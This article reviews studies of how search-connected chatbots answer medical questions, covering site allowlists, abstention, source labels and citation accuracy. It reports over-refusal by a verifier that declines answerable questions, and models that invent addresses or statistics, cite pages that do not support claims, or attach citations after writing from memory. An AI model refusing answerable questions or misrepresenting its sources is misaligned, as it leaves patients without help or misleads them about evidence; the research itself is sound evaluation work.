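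Patients can't change these settings from an ordinary chat window, except in ChatGPT's deep research mode, where users can enter their own list of sites. Otherwise, the chatbot's developer controls them. With Anthropic's tool, an administrator can also restrict the domains for a whole organisation, and developers there can narrow that list but not widen it.

Naming a site in the question sometimes works without a filter. OpenAI's guide for agent developers includes a sample request to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red, with no domain filter set. In a test run in September 2026, the agent searched NASA's site and based its answer on a NASA page. But this was one run on an easy question, and nothing would have stopped the agent from searching elsewhere.

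### A test on 130 neurology questions

Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, measured how an allowlist affects medical answers. They used 130 questions they had written from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half asked for facts, and half were case vignettes, which describe a patient and require the model to apply several recommendations.

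Three Perplexity models answered each question four times with the whole web available, then four more times with the search restricted to the academy's website (aan.com) and its journals' site (neurology.org). Sonar, the basic model, ran on Llama 3.3 70B. Sonar-Pro also ran on Llama 3.3 70B but could take in more source text. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals that draws only on an index of biomedical literature. They again entered each question four times, but the tool gave the same answer each time, so its results are based on about 130 distinct answers. In total, there were 3,640 answers to rate.

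Two physicians with a background in neurology rated the answers without knowing which system had produced each one, and a third settled disagreements. A correct answer scored 2, even if its reasoning contained minor errors. An answer scored 1 (inaccurate) if it was partly incomplete or had small errors that could mislead, and 0 (wrong) if it failed to address the question or contained incorrect or potentially harmful information.

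| System | Correct, open web | Correct, restricted search | Change in average score (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| OpenEvidence | – | 82.5% (own index) | – |

All three Perplexity models improved with the restriction, and the weakest, basic Sonar, gained the most. It scored nearly as high as the other two did without the restriction. With the restriction, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored higher than OpenEvidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

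The gains look less impressive for the answers that matter most to patients. With the open web, Sonar gave wrong answers 11.7% of the time, and the restriction cut this by about a third. In the two stronger models, the rate of wrong answers hardly changed. The scores show the same thing, because the scale works out as:

average score = 1 + share correct − share wrong

For Sonar-Pro, the share of correct answers rose by 0.079 and the average score by 0.08, so the share of wrong answers can hardly have fallen. The restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones. That is a benefit, since an incomplete answer can mislead, but it suggests that bad web pages were not the main cause of the stronger models' worst errors. The allowlist may also have prevented some wrong answers and caused others by excluding a useful page.

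Answers also varied when the researchers repeated a question. The ratings differed between attempts for almost a third of the questions with open-web Sonar, compared with 13% with restricted Sonar-Pro. Because these are different models, the gap can't be attributed to the restriction alone.

All the Perplexity models did worse on case vignettes than on factual questions. The odds of a higher rating were 1.95 to 4.28 times as great for factual questions, depending on the model and whether the restriction was on. For OpenEvidence the odds ratio was 1.44, and the data were compatible with no difference. Patients' questions often resemble the vignettes. "From which week should pregnant women avoid ibuprofen?" is a factual question, but a woman at 24 weeks who also has kidney disease needs someone to apply the advice to her case.

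### What the sources had to do with it

The researchers also classified every citation as professional (journals, official guidelines and pages from professional societies) or nonprofessional (news sites, blogs and general health portals). Sonar answers that cited at least one nonprofessional source had half the odds of a higher rating, while those that cited the AAN or its journals had about twice the odds.

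This doesn't show that the bad sources caused the bad answers. A difficult or obscure question might lead the search to blogs and also be hard to answer from any source. The comparison between open and restricted searches is better evidence, because the models answered the same questions both ways.

In Sonar-Pro, only the guideline citations were clearly associated with better answers, and in Sonar-Reasoning-Pro neither kind of source made a significant difference. Masanneck and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit most from not having to judge sources of mixed quality. If so, today's much stronger models might gain less from an allowlist. But Sonar-Reasoning-Pro still gained nearly eight percentage points in correct answers, so a strong model may need the right page even if the wrong ones don't mislead it.

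The study did not test models searching the open web with a typed instruction to use only the AAN's sites, so it can't show how much of the improvement a patient could get from the instruction alone.

### The answers were on the permitted sites

The design makes it hard to apply the results to other questions. The researchers wrote the questions from AAN guidelines and then restricted the search to the sites that publish those guidelines, so they knew the approved sites contained every answer. A hospital or patient choosing a list of sites doesn't know whether those sites will contain the answer to the next question.

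The scoring also favours the restricted search because the raters, in effect, judged answers by whether they agreed with the AAN. If a European guideline recommends a different treatment, an open search might find it, and the raters could mark down an answer that many European neurologists would accept.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer three replies. They had paraphrased some of the material, so a model couldn't always match the wording of a page. If the test had only required looking up answers, one might expect scores close to 100%, but no system achieved that. OpenEvidence, whose index covers far more than the AAN, performed similarly, which they take as a sign that the authority of the sources mattered more than the particular sites.

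The first two replies show that the questions were not trivial, but the models could find them difficult and still benefit from having access to the answers. The comparison with OpenEvidence is weaker than it looks. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, which is closer to the 81.2% that Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored on the open web than to the 89.0% it scored with the restriction. If authoritative literature in general had produced the gain, OpenEvidence might have shown more of it. But OpenEvidence runs on an undisclosed system, so the difference could just as well come from the model.

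As a better test, the researchers propose asking the AAN-based questions while restricting the search to European guidelines. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would come from using good sources, but if it fell, the original gain would have depended on searching the sites that contained the answers.

Even so, the study gives a useful upper limit. With the search confined to the right sites, the best model still gave inaccurate or wrong answers 11% of the time. In the team's earlier study, GPT-4o, with direct access to only the relevant guidelines, did one or two percentage points worse than the two stronger Perplexity models with the restriction. A model must apply the right document correctly as well as find it.

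### Questions that the list doesn't cover

OpenAI's five-site sample list is sensible but leaves gaps. For ibuprofen at 24 weeks of pregnancy, it allows the FDA's 2020 warning but also the old label page. It excludes MedlinePlus, the NHS and the MHRA, any of which could have given the model the current 20-week threshold. For vaccines and autism, it allows the CDC's rewritten page and excludes the AAP's response. PubMed is on the list, so the model could still find the research that contradicts the CDC, but it would have to weigh individual studies against an official statement.

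An approved page that is wrong has more influence on the answer when the list excludes pages that would correct it. Adding more sites helps, but each addition also makes it more likely that the search will include something unreliable.

Perplexity's tool can also limit results to the past hour, day, week, month or year, but filtering by date is crude. A one-year limit might remove the old ibuprofen label, but it could also remove the 2020 warning, which is still current advice. Anthropic's tool instead returns the date the site last updated each page and leaves the model to judge.

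Sometimes the approved sites contain nothing relevant. Anthropic's search tool then returns an empty list of results rather than an error, because the search worked as intended. The allowlist doesn't restrict what the model does next, so the model can either tell the user that the approved sites had no answer or answer from what it learned in training.

A search engine confined to a few sites may return pages that don't answer the question more often than it returns nothing, because it will often return the closest pages it has. Someone who asks whether an herbal tea is safe with a blood thinner might get an official page about the blood thinner that never mentions the tea. The page looks relevant and comes from an approved site, so the model would have to detect that the answer is missing.

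A simple calculation shows why coverage matters. Suppose the list contains the answer to a share c of the questions, that the model answers a share a of these correctly, and that it answers a share m of the rest correctly from memory. Then:

share correct = c × a + (1 − c) × m

The neurology study kept c close to 1, and its best restricted result was a = 0.89. If a broader set of 1,000 questions had c = 0.8 and m = 0.5 (both invented numbers), the model would correctly answer 712 of the 800 covered questions and 100 of the other 200. That total of 812, or about 81%, matches the same model's accuracy on the open web in the study. If open search did equally well on the broader set, the allowlist would have no advantage with one question in five outside the list.

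If the model instead abstained on all 200 uncovered questions, it would give 712 correct answers, 100 fewer than before, and avoid 100 answers that were inaccurate or wrong. Abstaining is probably worthwhile for a question about a medicine in pregnancy, because the woman can ask a pharmacist. It is less worthwhile for someone who wants to know what a medical term means.

Masanneck and colleagues suggest choosing a new list of approved sites for each question. One model would identify the medical field and type of question and select suitable sites, and a second would search only those. This should cover more questions than any fixed list. But a model would again be choosing the trusted sources, and if it picked the wrong sites, the software would restrict the search to them. They propose the design for future work and did not test it.

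### Teaching a system to decline

A restricted search works best with a model that can recognise when the permitted documents are insufficient. Models are often poor at this, as the SMeL Test found when it gave them a single untrustworthy document. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds the decision to decline to answer into the system.

Their system works with a closed collection that contains PubMed abstracts, the clinical reference StatPearls, medical textbooks and selected Wikipedia articles. It answers a question in four steps:

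1. The search retrieves the 32 documents that best match the question.
2. A model called the verifier tries to write an argument for an answer, citing a document after each statement. If it can't, it produces a fixed refusal: "Insufficient evidence was identified in the retrieved content to support a medically reliable answer."
3. After a refusal, the verifier also describes what is missing. The system adds this to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
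4. Once the verifier has produced a valid argument, a second model uses it to write the answer.

For the herbal tea, the verifier might report that the documents describe the blood thinner but not its interaction with the tea. The next search would then look for that interaction instead of repeating the original query.

Ning and colleagues tested the system on multiple-choice questions from three medical collections, using two small 8-billion-parameter models. With the Qwen model, average accuracy was 66.5% without documents, 69.9% with ordinary retrieval and 72.6% with the full system. With the LLaMA model, the figures were 54.4%, 61.0% and 64.1%. The repeated searches added between 1.1 and 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection.

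However, the user never sees the refusal, because if all three rounds fail, the system answers from what the model learned in training. This makes sense in a multiple-choice exam, where a refusal scores no points and a guess may be right. But a patient who typed "rely only on" was trying to prevent such an answer. A medical chatbot could use the same design but stop after the third failure and show the user the refusal and the description of what was missing.

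The opposite error is declining to answer when the documents do contain the answer. The researchers call this over-refusal, and they trained the verifier on more than 17,000 examples, some of which taught it to avoid this error. On one collection, training reduced the over-refusal rate from 63.3% to 49.1%, which is still very high. Larger models probably do better, but the figure shows that a strict rule about evidence can make a system much less useful even when its documents are good.

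A user can ask for the same behaviour by adding a sentence such as "if the approved sites don't answer this, tell me so and stop," but this is also an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. A developer can handle a search that returns no results more reliably, because software can detect the empty list and display a fixed message without asking the model to write anything. It is harder to handle a search that returns related pages that don't answer the question, because a model has to read them to find that out.

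### Labelling sources instead of excluding them

An allowlist treats every listed page as equally reliable and excludes all others. Developers can instead allow a wider range of pages and tell the model how authoritative each one is. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Alibaba did this for a system that answers medical questions.

In early experiments, the system retrieved documents as plain text. The model could not reliably distinguish a popular science article from a core clinical guideline, and its citations were largely random. The team then labeled each retrieved passage with the source's name, publication date and an authority level of A, B or C. Clinical guidelines were level A, as was, for example, a passage from a 2024 edition of an internal medicine textbook. In the system prompt, the team instructed the model to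 prioritize level A and ignore low-confidence material.

With the labels, the model doesn't have to infer a source's quality from its style or address. The labels also make "use trusted sources" more like "choose by price", the kind of instruction that models followed well in the shopping experiments.

The researchers also trained the model to use the labels. They first showed it examples of answers with good citations, then counted how many test answers explicitly named an authoritative source. The share was 17% with 200 examples, 37% with 500 and 76% with 1,000, and did not improve with more. The team settled on about 1,000 examples that people had checked.

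A second stage of training rewarded the model according to fixed rules. The model gained points for citing a source in the right format and for choosing one from a reference set of suitable documents. It lost points for errors such as a wrong name, a repeated citation or a source outside that set. Between steps 100 and 700 of this stage, the share of answers with an authority citation rose from 31% to 60%, and citation accuracy rose from 82% to 96%.

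Those are the best results from an unsteady process. Fifty steps later, the share of answers with a citation had fallen back to 32% and the accuracy of those citations to 90%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 93 questions, in which case 96% would mean 54 correct citations out of 56. In this part of their work, Xu and colleagues measured whether the model named the right sources, not whether the labels made its medical advice more accurate.

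Labels have an advantage over an allowlist because they keep lower-ranked pages available for questions that no guideline addresses. A user could learn that the model found only level C evidence about the herbal tea, which is more informative than an empty search. But the lower-ranked pages are in the context again, so the model may use them when it shouldn't. Training reduces this risk, while an allowlist eliminates it for pages on unlisted sites.

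Someone also has to assign the levels. If the level depends on the publisher, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism would probably get an A, and so would the FDA's old ibuprofen label. For the ibuprofen question, the publication date is more useful than the level, because it would show that one FDA page dates from October 2020 and the other has no date.

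## Whether the cited page exists and supports the claim

An allowlist controls which sites a search can return. A reader who sees a link below an answer also needs to know whether the page exists (citation existence) and whether it supports the sentence it is cited for (citation support).

Suppose a chatbot writes "Ibuprofen is safe before 20 weeks of pregnancy" and links to the FDA's 2020 warning about NSAIDs. The page exists, is official and covers the right drugs, but it doesn't support the claim. The FDA warned of harm from around 20 weeks, which doesn't establish that ibuprofen is safe earlier. A reader who opened the page and saw "NSAIDs" and "20 weeks" might well think it supported the claim.

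### Precision and recall for an answer about ibuprofen

Researchers usually score support with two measures, because an answer can leave statements without backing and can also attach links that don't help. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, define them roughly as follows:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support at least part of their statement ÷ all citations

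Recall counts all of a statement's citations together, so two pages that each cover half of the statement are enough. The table shows the scores for an invented answer to the question about ibuprofen at 24 weeks.

| Statement | Page cited | Full support? | Citations that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA advises pregnant women to avoid NSAIDs such as ibuprofen from 20 weeks. | FDA warning, 2020 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
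| In rare cases, these drugs harm the baby's kidneys and lower the amniotic fluid. | FDA warning, 2020; NHS page on ibuprofen | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| At 24 weeks, a course of up to three days is safe. | NHS page on ibuprofen | No | 1 of 1 |
| Paracetamol is the best painkiller to take in pregnancy. | FDA's old ibuprofen label | No | 0 of 1 |
| If treatment lasts more than 48 hours, doctors should consider checking the fluid by ultrasound. | None | No | – |

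Two of the five statements have full support, so recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Four of the five citations help, so precision is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Some papers combine the two into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 53% here.

The NHS page does call paracetamol the best painkiller in pregnancy, and the ultrasound advice comes from the FDA's warning, but in the answer the first claim has the wrong link and the second has none. The low recall therefore doesn't mean that most of the answer is false.

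The statement about three days is the one that could hurt someone. The NHS says only that a course of up to three days may be OK, but the answer presents it as definitely safe at 24 weeks. The citation still gets full credit for precision because the page mentions a course of that length.

### Invented addresses in answers that used search

Models without search invent many of their references. Search should prevent this by putting real addresses in the model's context. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, reported that in an early test on medical questions, the one model that searched the web first did not produce invalid addresses.

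A larger test, published in April 2026 as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that some invented addresses remain. Researchers checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic products gave when answering research questions on finance, science and technology. Eight of the products were models with a search tool, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

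The researchers' software requested each address. If the server returned an error or didn't respond, the link counted as dead, unless the server was only refusing automated visitors. The software then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was stale. If it had none, the address counted as invented.

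By this test, the search-connected models invented 4.8% of their addresses and the deep research agents 10.7%. The agents' rate is high mostly because of Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. The eight search-connected models ranged from 3.0% to 8.8%, and six of them did worse than OpenAI's agent.

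Of the links OpenAI's agent gave, 10.1% were dead, but about two-thirds of those had once worked. This suggests that the agent found them in an outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's search-connected models gave no dead links that had once worked, so all their dead links counted as invented. However, each of those models supplied only 300 to 400 links.

The archive hasn't saved every page, so a real page missing from it would count as invented once it went offline. The researchers call their figures conservative lower bounds, but this error would make them too high.

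In the same study, researchers put questions from 32 fields to three models and told them to cite academic or scholarly sources, which is close to what Consumer Reports recommends. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include stale links as well as invented ones. Medicine was Claude's worst field, but GPT-5.1 did slightly better there than overall.

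The researchers took these addresses from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the model consulted but didn't cite. Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's addresses. The request for scholarly sources evidently didn't keep Reddit out of the search, though it may have affected the final answers.

### Reference lists from five chatbots

A reference can also be real but too incomplete or inaccurate to find. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues scored this in an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

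ScienceAlert, a news site, reports that the team also asked for ten scientific references at a time. In 25 attempts, no chatbot gave a fully accurate list. The median completeness score was 40%, and the errors ranged from wrong authors and broken links to invented papers. A real paper with missing details also loses points, so the score doesn't mean that 60% of the references were invented.

PsyPost reports that the versions tested included ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, so the audit provides little evidence about current chatbots. The team also wrote its questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which it acknowledges may have overstated how often ordinary users would get problematic answers.

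### SourceCheckup and the support for medical answers

A patient can spot a dead link by clicking on it, but someone has to read the page to tell whether a working link supports the claim. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates that reading.

The system first generates questions like those that people post on medical forums and collects a chatbot's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into single statements. "Ibuprofen can harm the baby's kidneys, so take paracetamol instead" would become two, one about the harm and one about the alternative. Finally, a language model checks whether the sources support each statement. In an early version of the work, the researchers used GPT-4 for this, and its judgments matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

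The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers, and sometimes contradicted them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement.

These models are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the gap between the figures for statements and answers doesn't depend on the model's age.

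### Why whole answers fail more often than single statements

An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so even a low error rate per statement can leave many answers with at least one unsupported statement. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-statement answer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being fully supported. Raising that to 95% would require each statement to have about a 99.5% chance of being supported.

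70% of GPT-4o's statements were supported, and slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If each statement's chance of being supported were independent of the others, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in certain answers, perhaps because the search had gone badly or the question was obscure. Clustering is better for patients than an even spread because more answers are fully supported, but a patient can't tell from the links whether theirs is one of them.

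The figure for individual sentences is more useful to a patient who will act on a single sentence, such as one giving a dose, while the figure for whole answers is more useful to someone who will follow the entire answer.

### Working links and failed fact checks in 2026

Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use web search to write research reports on questions from two general collections. They checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

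| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links in GPT-5.4's reports opened and led to pages on the right topic, but the cited pages failed to support more than half of the claims.

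The method probably makes support look worse than it is. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was meant for only one sentence, the others can be counted as unsupported. A claim is also counted as unsupported if the judge model is uncertain.

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two of the models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the pass rate for facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Link quality fell only slightly. The researchers attribute the drop in the pass rate for facts to models confusing facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Longer reports might also have more uncited sentences for each citation, which would lower the pass rate under the counting rule. The shortest searches may also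 have produced very few citations, since 78.6% could be 11 out of 14.

The result is a reason to be cautious about deep research modes, although the questions were not medical. A patient might assume that a report based on 100 pages is better supported than a short answer based on three.

### Quotations from trusted guidelines

Giving a model only trusted text may not ensure that its sources support its claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested nearly this situation in *Verifiable by Construction* in September 2026. They had a model write 222 questions based on particular sections of four clinical guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. For each question, all 14 tested models received the same retrieved sections.

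The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Software checked that the quote appeared in the cited section, and a judge model decided whether the quotes alone supported every detail of the claim. If the quotes supported only part of the claim, the judge usually then searched the sections for the missing evidence.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Claims supported after the extra search |
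| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote it gave as support covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start. A pregnant reader who checked the quote might not have noticed the omission, because the rest of the claim was confirmed.

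Additions like this caused 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quoted recommendation, as with the NHS advice in the invented ibuprofen answer. Only two of the 7,049 quoted claims from all 14 models were outright contradictions.

Most of the evidence missing from Claude Opus 5's quotes was in guideline sections it had read, so its low figure doesn't mean that it ignored the guidelines. It also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which gave each quote more to support, but it scored lower on sentences of similar length too. When the researchers changed the prompt to require quotes for every point in a sentence, support improved for most models.

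These percentages aren't comparable with those from SourceCheckup or *Cited but Not Verified*, where the judge could use more of the page than a quote. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers knew the guidelines contained the answers. Even so, after the extra search, 7% to 8% of the claims from the three best models in the table lacked full support or a usable quote.

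A purpose-built system had broadly similar results. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a tool that adds scientific evidence and personal stories to other patients' health posts. A doctor reviewed 50 claims whose quotes had passed an automatic check and found that the individual quoted sources directly supported 43. In five of the other seven, the tool had combined information from several sources.

The doctor also reviewed 20 cases in which the citation had failed the automatic check. Of all 70 claims, 69 were medically accurate. A bad citation is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, at least in a carefully built tool, but the reader still can't confirm the claim from that source.

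Patients can ask the chatbot for the exact sentence that supports an important claim, then search the page for it. They should compare the details in the claim with those in the sentence, such as the dose, the week of pregnancy and words like "may", because a genuine quote about the right drug can still leave one of them out.

### Where research agents lose the support

A deep research system often divides the work among several agents. Typically, searchers find pages and extract passages, researchers turn the passages into notes with citations, and an orchestrator combines the notes into the final report. The system can lose a fact or its source at each handover.

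Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems in August 2026. They took sentences in the final reports that the citations did not support and compared each one with what the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had passed on its material correctly, they checked the agent before it, and so on back towards the original pages.

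They sorted the errors into four types, which the ibuprofen question can illustrate:

1. In a hallucination, the agent adds something that isn't in its material. The notes might give the 20-week threshold, and the report might add an invented percentage of babies harmed.
2. In uncited input reliance, the agent uses a note that never had a source.
3. In an uncited output, the note has a link to the FDA's warning, but the agent leaves the link out.
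4. With insufficient citations, the agent combines advice from the FDA and the NHS in one sentence and keeps only the FDA link.

| System | Citation recall | Share of errors from the orchestrator | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

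In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors in the final reports were therefore lost or missing citations. As with Claude Opus 5's short quotes, the material often supported the sentence, but the reader didn't get the right link to it. The problem was worse in TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to real sources that didn't contain them.

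The orchestrator got a large share of the blame partly because of how Hirsch and colleagues assigned it. They started at the end of the chain and stopped at the first agent that had made an error. If a researcher agent's note was wrong and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator got the blame. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from their notes, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator, although many of those sentences never reached a report. The automatic verdicts also matched human labels only 76% of the time.

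Agents did best when they handled one document at a time. AI-Q's searchers made mistakes in 3.8% of the passages they extracted from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences they wrote to summarise several pages. A question that one official page can answer should therefore be safer than one that requires combining several.

Hirsch and colleagues then added one sentence to the orchestrator's prompt, telling it not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, AI-Q's citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. This is one of the few direct tests of a short instruction about sources, but each average has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so a difference of five could be due to chance. Replacing the researchers' notes with passages from the cited pages raised recall by the same amount and improved precision more than the instruction did, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

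### Checking an answer after the model has written it

Software can also check the citations after the model has written its answer. The easiest check is whether the links work. In the April 2026 study of web addresses, three models had a tool that tested every link, and they could replace the bad ones before finishing. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

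The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or to a site that was running but blocked access. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad. The tool also doesn't check the pages' content, so a model could replace an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim, and the tool would accept it.

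When a citation doesn't support a statement, finding one that does requires another search. In MedCite, Wang and colleagues have the model retrieve documents and cite them as it writes its answer. The system then searches PubMed again for each statement and adds suitable citations. The second search helps because documents that match a question about ibuprofen in pregnancy may not cover a particular sentence about amniotic fluid. On BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, the second search raised GPT-4o's citation recall from 54% to 85%.

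The researchers also tried having the model write from memory and adding the citations afterwards. The table has GPT-4o's results for all three methods on PubMedQA, a collection of questions based on research abstracts.

| Method | Correct short answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search first, cite while writing | 75.6% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Write from memory, then find citations | 50.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% |
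| Search first, then search again for each statement | 75.6% | 84.5% | 89.4% |

When the model wrote from memory and looked for sources afterwards, its citations were far better than when it searched first, but only half of its answers were correct. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can find a source for a statement that doesn't help to answer the question, so an answer can score high on support and still be wrong. A source found afterwards also can't have shaped what the model wrote.

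A checker can also correct individual facts in the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this approach to medical answers that already use retrieved documents, because such answers can still contain false statements. If the checker is right, changing an unsupported claim is safer than searching until some page seems to support it.

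Checkers make mistakes too. In the early SourceCheckup test, GPT-4 disagreed with the doctors roughly 12% of the time. Suppose a checker is wrong that often, is equally likely to be wrong about any statement, and reviews 100 statements, 10 of which lack support. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 11 supported statements, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. The doctors aren't a perfect standard either, since the experts who judged MedCite's citations sometimes disagreed with each other, especially over partial support.

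Even a perfect check of links and support would miss some of the errors that matter most to a patient. It would pass an answer that accurately reported the FDA's old ibuprofen label. It would also miss an answer's failure to mention the risk for someone with kidney disease, because there would be no sentence to check. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the source's adequacy for the user's situation and intended action as a separate question.

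## Whether the answer came from the page it cites

Suppose a chatbot writes "The FDA advises pregnant women to avoid NSAIDs from 20 weeks" and links to the FDA's 2020 warning. Even if the link works and the page supports the sentence, the model may have written the sentence from memory and added the link because the page matched it.

A citation is faithful if the claim depended on the cited page, so that the model would have written something else if the page had been missing or had said 22 weeks. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model had the page in its context, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. A user who tells a chatbot to "rely only on" trusted sources is asking for this dependence, which an instruction to "cite" them doesn't require.

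### Three origins of the same sentence

The sentence about 20 weeks would look the same to the reader in each of these cases:

- The model took the threshold from the FDA's warning.
- The model recalled the threshold from training and then linked to a page that matched. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.
- The model took the threshold from a page it doesn't cite, such as a parenting blog, and credited the FDA.

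Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a simple measure of dependence. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so software can calculate how likely a claim is with and without the cited text:

probability drop = log p(claim, given all pages) − log p(claim, given all pages except the cited one)

The table shows this for the number "20" in the sentence, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms. It also includes a second comparison, in which the software removes every page.

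| Where "20" came from | Probability with all pages | Without the FDA page | Without any page | Drop without the FDA page | Drop without any page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA page | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Memory | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| An uncited blog | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.20 |

In the top row, the drop is log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20, so the claim depended heavily on the FDA page. Removing only that page gives the same small drop whether the number came from the model's memory or from the blog. Removing all the pages distinguishes these two cases, because the model can still produce the number if it came from memory but not if it came from the blog.

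The measure can miss a page the model used. If the FDA and MedlinePlus pages both give the 20-week threshold, removing either one barely changes the answer's probability, even if the model used the page it cited. Patients also can't run the test, because ordinary chat windows don't show probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues add the drop to a score for whether the cited text is enough by itself, and use the total to pick the best of several candidate citations. This selection, together with further training, raised a small model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on five sets of long-document tasks. But F1 measures support, so the gain doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately scores whether the answer is correct, whether it cites the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

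### Matching citations afterwards

Wallat and colleagues call citations unfaithful by design if a system finds them only after writing the answer, as one of the methods tested in MedCite did. A system that writes its citations along with the answer could be faithful. They tested one such system, Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first answered real users' questions from Natural Questions, a standard collection, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took short phrases from the answers that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four words or word fragments, and added each one to the end of a different passage that gave no evidence for it. For example, "Emperor penguin" might appear after a paragraph on another subject. They ran the questions again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase.

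The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was a random one, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for some other fact.

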